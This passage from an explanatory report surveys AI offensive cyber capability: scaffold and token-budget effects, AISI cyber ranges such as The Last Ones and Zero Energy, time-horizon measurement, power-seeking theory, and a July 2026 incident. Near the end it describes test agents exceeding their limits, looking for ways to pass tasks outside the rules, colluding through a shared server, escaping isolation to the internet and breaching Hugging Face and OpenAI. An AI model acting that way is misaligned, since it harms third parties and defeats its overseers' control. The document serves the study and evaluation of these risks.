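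The researchers then removed parts of Incalmo to see which ones mattered, testing ten models on ten of the networks. Without the general actions, the models had to combine 19 smaller ones themselves, and no model succeeded in any network. Without direct access to the database and the route service, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks. The choice of model made little difference. With the full toolkit, each of the ten succeeded in six to nine networks, and small models with Incalmo did better than large ones with only a command line.

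The toolkit therefore supplied much of the hacking skill. Sonnet 3.5 could plan the attack but not carry it out. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five of the toolkit's conventional programs with agents based on the model, the system failed in all three networks they tried.

The increase from 3 to 37 networks probably overstates what the toolkit would add elsewhere. The networks had no defenders, and the system counted as successful if it got at least one important asset in five attempts. It got every important asset in only nine networks. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new tools.

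Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran the same model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks, which are capture-the-flag challenges from security competitions. Of these scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents, Mistral Vibe is a simpler one, and CAI and GCAI are specialised for security.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved (of 33) | Cost per solved task |
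|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 15 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | $104 |
| All except Vibe, in parallel without sharing | 17 | $431 |
| All except Vibe, sharing their findings | 19 | $288 |

The best scaffolds solved twice as many tasks as the worst. Some of that gap may come from CAI's stricter limits, since it stops after 100 turns. Combining the scaffolds helped because they solved partly different tasks. Sharing findings added only two solved tasks, which is too few to be confident that sharing makes much difference. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the model and sells this kind of technology, so an independent replication would be useful.

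### What a larger token budget buys

An attacker can also get better results without changing the scaffold, by letting the agent run for longer. AISI tested this on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose log-linearly with the number of tokens used, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million, and had not levelled off. The attacker needs no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

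Log-linear means that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives its average with up to 100 million as 16. That is slightly under two extra steps per doubling. With rounded numbers, the pattern looks like this:

| Token budget | Steps completed | Extra tokens for the last two steps |
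|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 10 | – |
| 20 million | 12 | 10 million |
| 40 million | 14 | 20 million |
| 80 million | 16 | 40 million |

Opus 4.6 completes an average of about 10 + 2 × log₂(tokens ÷ 10 million) steps. More tokens keep adding steps, but each extra step takes more tokens than the last. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need more than eight further doublings, or tens of billions of tokens, to average all 32 steps. Switching to a better model improves results with far fewer tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same 100 million tokens, so changing the model added about as much as multiplying Opus 4.6's token budget by ten.

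Large token budgets were less useful until recently. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that the performance of many older models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from errors. In tests by AISI and Irregular, models from November 2025 could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Both labs used compaction or something similar to make such long runs possible, and AISI says it can't tell exactly how much of the improvement comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

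Runs cost little by the standards of organised crime. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker may also have to pay for many failed runs, so the total cost per success is more relevant. AISI found that this figure falls at first as the token budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to runs that have already gone wrong.

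A higher spending limit also seems to help attack more than defence, although the evidence is limited. Kassianik and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, up to $2.10 for each Cybench task, and it solved 86.4% of them. It would have solved 76.1% in the same runs if the limit had been $0.80. When the model investigated an attack from a company's security logs, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

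A larger token budget does not always help an attacking agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget brought one anonymous model almost no improvement on Cybench, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. An agent that runs out of tokens may have been close to success, or it may have been repeating steps without making progress.

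### Whether stronger models still need the help

Scaffolds may add less to newer models, which may no longer have the weaknesses that scaffolds compensate for. Anthropic's tests on a simulation of the Equifax network support this. Sonnet 3.5 made no progress with a command line, but with Incalmo it stole the data from all 48 databases. The newer Sonnet 4.5 stole data without Incalmo in two of five attempts, recognising the Struts flaw immediately and writing a working exploit from memory. Schneier (2026) wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that models were improving at this faster than he had expected.

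By spring 2026, a simple scaffold was enough for some much longer tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers deliberately used a basic scaffold and allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Mythos Preview still solved the six longest tasks, each estimated to take a human expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Kassianik and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only a command line and Python on Cybench, and it solved 94.1% of the tasks with about 21 tool calls each, compared with about 145 for DeepSeek v4 Flash.

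The trend is similar in ordinary programming. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected *SWE-bench Verified* scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

A scaffold can't add much to a score already close to 100%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a mid-level model for this reason, since a frontier model would have solved the easier tasks in any scaffold and hidden the differences between scaffolds. Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on five of the nine simulated networks that Anthropic used. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 isolated tasks at least once, but only 7 of 11 long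 scenarios, with an average success rate of 28%. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes those scenarios, lists typical failures such as losing track of the situation and following a plan into a dead end. Memory, checking and division of work are meant to reduce these failures.

The most direct test of the objection comes from outside cybersecurity. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds across five models on general research and reasoning tasks. Its preregistered prediction was that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks, Anthropic's strongest model gained the most from a structured scaffold. The advantage of using several agents did not extend to the Google and OpenAI models, so the study gives a reason to doubt the objection but does not show that stronger models generally depend more on scaffolds.

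The choice of model still matters when the scaffold is good. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), three models attacked simulated networks using the same scaffold, and only Opus 4.6 could sustain a multi-step intrusion at every level of difficulty. The choice of model looked unimportant with Incalmo because Incalmo's programs did most of the technical work.

Stronger models have less need for toolkits that supply hacking skill. This helps attackers, because standard tools and a bigger token budget are much easier to get than a research team's custom toolkit. Stronger models still seem to benefit from memory, parallel agents and large budgets on long operations, so a model's failure in a simple scaffold is weak evidence that it would fail in a better one.

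## Carrying an intrusion through a whole network without human direction

To take over Marlow Freight, the intruders had to get through the gateway, find a password, map the network and reach one server after another before they could demand money. A 2026 model can often do each of these jobs separately. Doing them all in a row, with nobody to correct mistakes, is much harder. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a December 2025 AISI finding that frontier models still struggled with realistic challenges that require success at several stages. A year later, two models took over a hardened simulated network in every run they completed.

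### Why long chains fail

Suppose an attack has n necessary steps, and an agent succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it completes the attack is pⁿ.

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts, because 0.90³² ≈ 0.03. At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of them, about fifteen times as many.

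This can make progress look sudden. A model might get slightly better at the individual steps with every release and still complete almost no intrusions, until another small improvement lets it complete half its attempts.

Recovering from mistakes has an even larger effect. If each attempt at a step fails 10% of the time, an agent that notices the failure and can make one independent second attempt gets stuck only when both fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In general, with r such retries, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(r+1), where p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

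| Attempts allowed per step | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97% |

Retrying each failed step once therefore helps more than raising the first-attempt success rate from 90% to 98%. It also adds little work, since an agent that fails one step in ten needs only about three extra attempts over the whole attack. But the agent has to notice the failure, and one that wrongly records a password as working won't retry that step.

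### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the steps are equally hard, which is untrue of AISI's 32-step attack. AISI reported that the best single run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 steps, which it estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. An expert would therefore spend about 16 minutes on each of the first 22 steps, on average, and about 48 minutes on each of the last ten. The model had completed 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the work, measured by expert time. A model also can't finish the attack if there is even one step it can't do.

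Retries are rarely independent either. An agent often fails because it lacks knowledge it needs or has misunderstood the situation, and the same agent is likely to fail again for the same reason. Suppose half of the failures at each step recur no matter how often the agent retries. One retry then raises the success rate per step from 90% to only 94.5%, and the 32-step attack succeeds 16% of the time, compared with 72% if retries were independent. Even with unlimited retries, the agent could not get above 95% per step, or 19% for the attack. To recover from such a failure, the agent has to find out what went wrong and try something different.

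The steps also affect one another. An administrator's password can make the next ten steps easy, while a clumsy attempt can lock an account or alert the security team. If defenders respond to one failed attempt in five by removing the agent from the network, each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 97.2%. Our agent with one retry per step then finishes 40% of its attacks, down from 72%. A test in which being noticed has no consequences leaves out this risk of retrying.

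Most networks have more than one route to the valuable machines, so an agent that reaches a dead end may be able to go back and try another. If two routes each had a 30% chance of success, and the chances were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one would succeed.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an agent can safely attempt a multi-stage attack. AISI describes it as having about 20 machines in four *subnets*, or separate sections of a network. The agent starts with access to the network and must take full control of it. Experts built the range so that exploiting each vulnerability lets the agent reach the next.

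AISI has published two estimates of how long the attack would take a human expert. The paper that introduced the range gave 14 hours. In April 2026, AISI estimated 20 hours, and it later repeated "roughly 20". The range has 32 steps in both accounts, and neither estimate comes from timing people who carried out the whole attack. The later figure is the better one to use because AISI has kept to it, but the difference of more than 40% is a good reason not to treat such estimates as precise. The counts of completed steps and runs don't depend on either estimate.

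The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps of the attack with 10 million tokens. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly ten steps with the same budget, but it never finished the attack, even with 100 million tokens.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI gave it ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed all 32 steps in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test one skill at a time, it succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025.

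We can use these numbers to roughly check the chain formula. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing the attack in 30% of attempts would correspond to a success rate of 96.3% per step, and the unsuccessful runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. They stopped after about 18, as we would expect if the hardest steps come late. Ten runs are too few to confirm this, but the pattern agrees with AISI's estimates of how long each part would take a human.

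In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version of the same model saved later in its development, finished six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had also finished three, but the newer version's better result could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about one time in five.

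The Last Ones is an easy target because nobody defends the network, it lacks defensive tools that companies often use, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had given it access to the network. A firm like Marlow may well have such systems.

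### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates a short, seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in factories and power stations. The range's network has an office section and a section that controls the equipment, called *operational technology*.

The most recent models in AISI's first study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past three. Mythos Preview did not complete the range in April 2026 either. AISI cautioned that this result does not show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office part of the network and never reached that equipment.

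The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of real improvement than the change on The Last Ones, because the model finished an attack that the earlier version had failed to complete. GPT-5.5 did not complete the range, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
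|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The newer Mythos Preview was less reliable on the seven-step attack than on the 32-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. That number depends partly on how finely the designers divide the work. Success rates per step are not comparable between the two attacks either, because the steps differ so much in size. A 30% completion rate implies about 96% success per step on a 32-step attack but only 84% on a seven-step attack.

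Cooling Tower has the same weaknesses as The Last Ones, in that nobody monitors the network and the agent starts with access to it. A completed run is evidence that the model can get through this sequence of steps, but not that it could do so in a plant where operators would notice equipment behaving strangely.

### Zero Energy

Once models could finish both ranges, AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

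#### The network and the goal

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its Windows computers are divided among three *Active Directory forests*, one for ordinary business, one for managing the network and one for research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each forest is a separate installation of it with its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over one does not automatically control the others.

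Several of the research company's defences would have hindered Marlow's intruders. The intruders found an administrator's password in a file on a minor machine. The research company's administrators work from a dedicated computer, which makes their passwords less likely to end up elsewhere. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic so that an intruder can't easily read or alter messages between machines. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on individual computers, blocks some attacks automatically.

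The agent starts on a machine with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no passwords for the company's systems. To succeed, it must obtain and submit the password hash of the main administrator account in the research forest. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.

Most importantly, AISI did not plant a route to the goal in Zero Energy, and the designers did not know whether one existed. The Last Ones has a planted solution, so an agent can safely assume that it will find a route if it keeps trying. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays an account that the NCSC's reviewers examined Zero Energy's design and found no complete path to the goal.

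#### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol from the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra from September, and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from shortly before its release in mid-November.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

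Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. This is less than the 100 million AISI allowed on the earlier ranges. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices and exclude the work of setting up an attack, but they would be a minor expense for a criminal group. Neither median time is long for an intrusion, since the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days. The newer model appeared only about two months after its predecessor and was nearly three times as fast.

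GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra is clearly far more reliable on this network than Mythos Preview was on a much easier one in the spring.

How the models worked may matter more than their score. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave them only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and communication protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

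An agent that can work out why a step failed and find another method can get past many failures that would otherwise be permanent. This makes it more likely to complete a whole chain of steps than an agent that only repeats what failed, which has the low ceiling described above. The difference could help explain why one model never succeeded and its successor always did, although part of the jump may be because a test with only one goal hides gradual progress.

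Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, but progress still exceeded them.

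#### The router error and other help

An error in a router, which directs traffic between parts of the network, made the attack easier than AISI intended. The agents were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and use them to reach the interior. The error let them skip that stage. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach protected services directly from their starting machine, though they still had no passwords.

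AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside the network. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside, not of whether they can get into such a network from the internet.

The error weakens the claim that the models defeated the network as its designers planned it, and not every run should count as defeating all the listed defences. The remaining work was still not trivial, since Sol failed on the same range. The error also resembles mistakes that real companies make. AISI's own checks missed it, and the models found a way to use it. An organisation could similarly miss an open route into its network and believe there is none.

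AISI had also switched off a group of Windows security features that did not work well in its simulation. One of these was Credential Guard, which makes it harder for malicious software to steal stored login secrets by isolating them. This is a substantial omission in a test whose goal is to steal a password hash, and some of the routes through the network might have been harder with Credential Guard on. The machines also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, which would be unacceptable in a carefully run network but is fairly ordinary in practice because most organisations install patches slowly.

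During the attack, the endpoint protection could block some actions automatically, but no security team, human or AI, was there to investigate an alert and disconnect a machine. The agents could make mistakes for 15 or 40 hours without anyone reacting. In the calculation above, a defender who responded to only one failed attempt in five reduced the success rate from 72% to 40%, and an agent inventing new techniques probably fails many more times than the formula assumes.

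AISI had also disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions of the models from helping with cyberattacks. This is the right choice for finding out what a model can do, but someone using a public version would have to get around the safeguards first.

Finally, the network was small and unusual. It had no real users to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in real companies. Old systems and careless users would give an attacker more openings, but the cloud services many companies rely on would require other techniques.

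Lack of internet access also held the models back, because they couldn't look up documentation or download tools. AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved the results, and it describes the findings as a minimum rather than a limit on what the models can do.

The NCSC published a companion post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine, he wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

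### Evidence from other testers

Researchers outside AISI have also tested whether models can complete long attacks. PACEbench, a benchmark published in October 2025, separates tasks with a single vulnerable machine from more complicated ones, where the agent may have to pick out the vulnerable machines among secure ones, use one compromised machine to reach the next, or get past an active defence. The seven models in the study struggled with the complicated tasks, and none got past the defences. These results provide a baseline from before the jump of 2026, but they are weak evidence of what later models can do.

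In more recent tests, Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on average 94% of the time on isolated tasks in simulated network attacks, but only 28% of the time on long scenarios. If each long scenario were a chain of steps, each of which Sol completed 94% of the time, about 20 steps would lower its success rate to roughly 28%. The actual scenarios are messier than this calculation assumes, but we would expect a gap like this when the chance of failure compounds over many steps.

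GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the isolated network tasks, so those tasks can no longer measure improvement. It also solved a long scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

Irregular found no such improvement in evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%. In Zero Energy, Astra succeeded every time and Sol never did, but no security team was trying to catch them. Zero Energy tests the skills that improved most between these two models. Evasion would matter more with a security team on duty, and Irregular's results suggest that it hardly changed.

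### How to measure a cyber time horizon

Each cyber range gives a detailed picture of one attack, but ranges are hard to compare, and AISI had only two in the spring of 2026. To track progress over several years, AISI uses a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need.

AISI estimates it from a set of separate hacking tasks, such as breaking into a website or figuring out how a compiled program works.

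1. AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. It runs a model on all the tasks with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It compares the model's success rates with the human times. Success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it falls to 80%.
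4. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and runs to see how much the answer varies.
5. It fits an exponential curve through the horizons of the best models of each period. The *doubling time* is how long the curve takes to rise by a factor of two.

For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that resemble those in the collection and take an expert 16 minutes. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time, so the estimate does not imply that the model can do everything an expert does in 16 minutes.

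An agent's time horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. If the agent had the same risk of failing in every hour's worth of expert work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. An agent that completed half of its ten-hour tasks would then be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about three hours. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if they use the same success rate.

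### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which implies growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, which implies a factor of about 5.9 a year.

The revision is better understood as a new estimate of how fast the recent models had been improving. It does not mean that progress almost doubled in speed between November and February, because most of the period covered by the later estimate had already passed by November. That period began in late 2024, when the first *reasoning models* appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

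The estimate is based on few models, but no single model determines it. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. METR's result is only partly independent confirmation, because programming and hacking are related skills and both series track models from many of the same companies.

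Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would take about 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Mythos Preview appeared roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. The comparison exaggerates the jump if Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its day, and perfect scores on a few tasks do not establish a time horizon of eight hours. Still, these caveats do not easily explain such a large gap. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated leap or the start of a faster trend.

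### Why the tasks ran out

A time horizon can only be measured if the model sometimes fails. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview never failed any of those six, so its success rate stayed above 80% at every task length AISI could test. Its true horizon might be a little longer than the longest task or many times longer, and AISI cannot tell which from its data. The upper ends of AISI's uncertainty ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are therefore very high.

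Without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the models already succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it understates what the newest ones can do, because they benefit more than older models from a larger token budget. For attackers willing to pay for long runs, the horizon may therefore have grown faster than it did in AISI's tests.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Each timing of a 12-hour task takes 12 hours of a scarce specialist's time, and a single timing is unreliable because experts differ in speed. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, so the horizon estimates are least certain at the lengths that matter most for the newest models.

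Harder ranges can show that a model has passed a certain level, but they too stop distinguishing between models once the models solve them every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, so they now differ on it only in time and cost, and a better model could not achieve a higher completion rate. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly and to start some agents outside the network and others inside. It also said in May that it was working on adding active defences to its ranges, which would give failed attempts consequences that they currently lack.

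## When an agent attacks systems as a means to another goal

In the tests described so far, someone had asked for the attack. But an agent used a stray password to finish its report on Marlow Freight's late deliveries without being asked to attack anything. A similar but much larger incident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

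Researchers had been predicting this general kind of behaviour since 2008. Their argument explains a lot about the 2026 incidents, but some of the agents' actions fit it badly.

### Why unrelated goals call for the same means

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot that cares only about winning would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. Even with no wish to hurt people, it would do this because it can't win if somebody switches it off and would play better with more computing power.

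Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach another goal. It is convergent if it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples include staying in operation, reasoning better and acquiring resources. In hacking, the most relevant examples are access to other systems, computing resources and freedom from interruption.

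An administrator's password at Marlow would help an agent whether its goal was to write the report on late deliveries, cut the fuel bill or stop the lorries. If we see an agent take the password, we therefore learn very little about its final goal, and the attack is only weak evidence of malice. Giving an agent a harmless goal also does little to ensure that it won't attack systems.

The argument depends on three premises:

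1. The agent chooses actions by how much they help its goal.
2. More access really would help.
3. Nothing in the agent's goals or training weighs heavily enough against taking it.

Most of the disagreement is about the first and third. A language model has learned from human writing and from feedback in training, and it may act more from habit than from calculation. A well-trained assistant may also have a goal closer to "produce the report in a way the customer would accept", and breaking into a system doesn't serve that goal. Omohundro's claim allows for this, because he was describing tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them.

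### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an *optimal* policy collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state s as follows:

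POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the state itself. V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts compared with the step before. E is an average over many possible reward functions, each representing a possible goal. Roughly, a state has high power if an agent could do well from it whatever its goal.

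Suppose an agent is at a fork. The left path leads to one final state, such as being switched off, and the right path lets the agent choose among three others. We assign the four final states rewards at random, all from the same distribution, and assume the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Each final state is equally likely to be the best, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With n final states on the right, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

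The theorems also apply to rewards that aren't random. Any reward function can be changed by shuffling which state gets which reward. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many of these shuffles favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

This result is narrower than it may sound. It counts possible reward functions, but developers do not choose theirs at random. It also concerns optimal policies, and no trained model is optimal. "Power" here means having options, which could be as harmless as keeping a spare copy of a file. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that a similar tendency appears in any decision procedure that can easily be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its parameters. Whether training a language model produces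 such a procedure is an empirical question. The theorems help explain why access is useful for most goals, but they don't give the probability that a particular model will break into a system.

### A toy example: when does breaking in pay?

The numbers in this toy example do not describe any real model. An agent's payoff is 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it fails. If it works honestly, it succeeds with probability 0.2. It could instead try to break into a server that holds the answer, which reduces its payoff by 0.1, for effort and risk, whether or not the break-in works.

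If the break-in works with probability q, it is worth q − 0.1 on average. The honest attempt is worth 0.2.

| Chance that the break-in works | Value of breaking in | Value of working honestly | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.20 | Work honestly |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 | Equal |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.20 | Break in |

The agent's goal and the difficulty of its task are the same in every row. Its behaviour changes only because its hacking skill does. The agent in the first row would appear well behaved in a safety test, but you couldn't predict from that how it would behave after an upgrade.

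More generally, if honest work succeeds with probability p, and breaking in succeeds with probability q but carries a penalty c, the agent breaks in when q > p + c. A harder task lowers p, so the agent will break in at a lower level of skill. If the task is impossible, p is zero, and the threshold in our example falls from 30% to 10%. The threshold also falls to 10% if the agent has already tried honest work and failed, because it no longer has a chance of honest success to give up.

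A small deterrent does little to stop a skilled agent. If break-ins always worked, the deterrent would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.8 to make honest work equally attractive.

The example assumes that the agent decides whether to break in by weighing the drawbacks against the benefits. A model that treats "stay within the authorised systems" as a firm rule would not make this calculation, and greater skill would not change what it did. The incidents of 2026 can help us find out which of these descriptions fits real models.

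### The July attack on Hugging Face

There are two detailed accounts of this attack, OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is an independent investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

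The agents were taking ExploitGym, and their instructions said only an attack through the flaw specified for each task would count. OpenAI had run the models without the classifiers and other safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

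Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not make progress looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the server and used it to reach the internet.

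They found login credentials on the internet that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories and some other private data. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

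The agents also attacked OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they were able to read 956 secrets stored in the company's internal systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the shared server as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server failed under the load, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, switched to a fresh server and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were leaving each other messages again the next day.

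### What the agents were looking for

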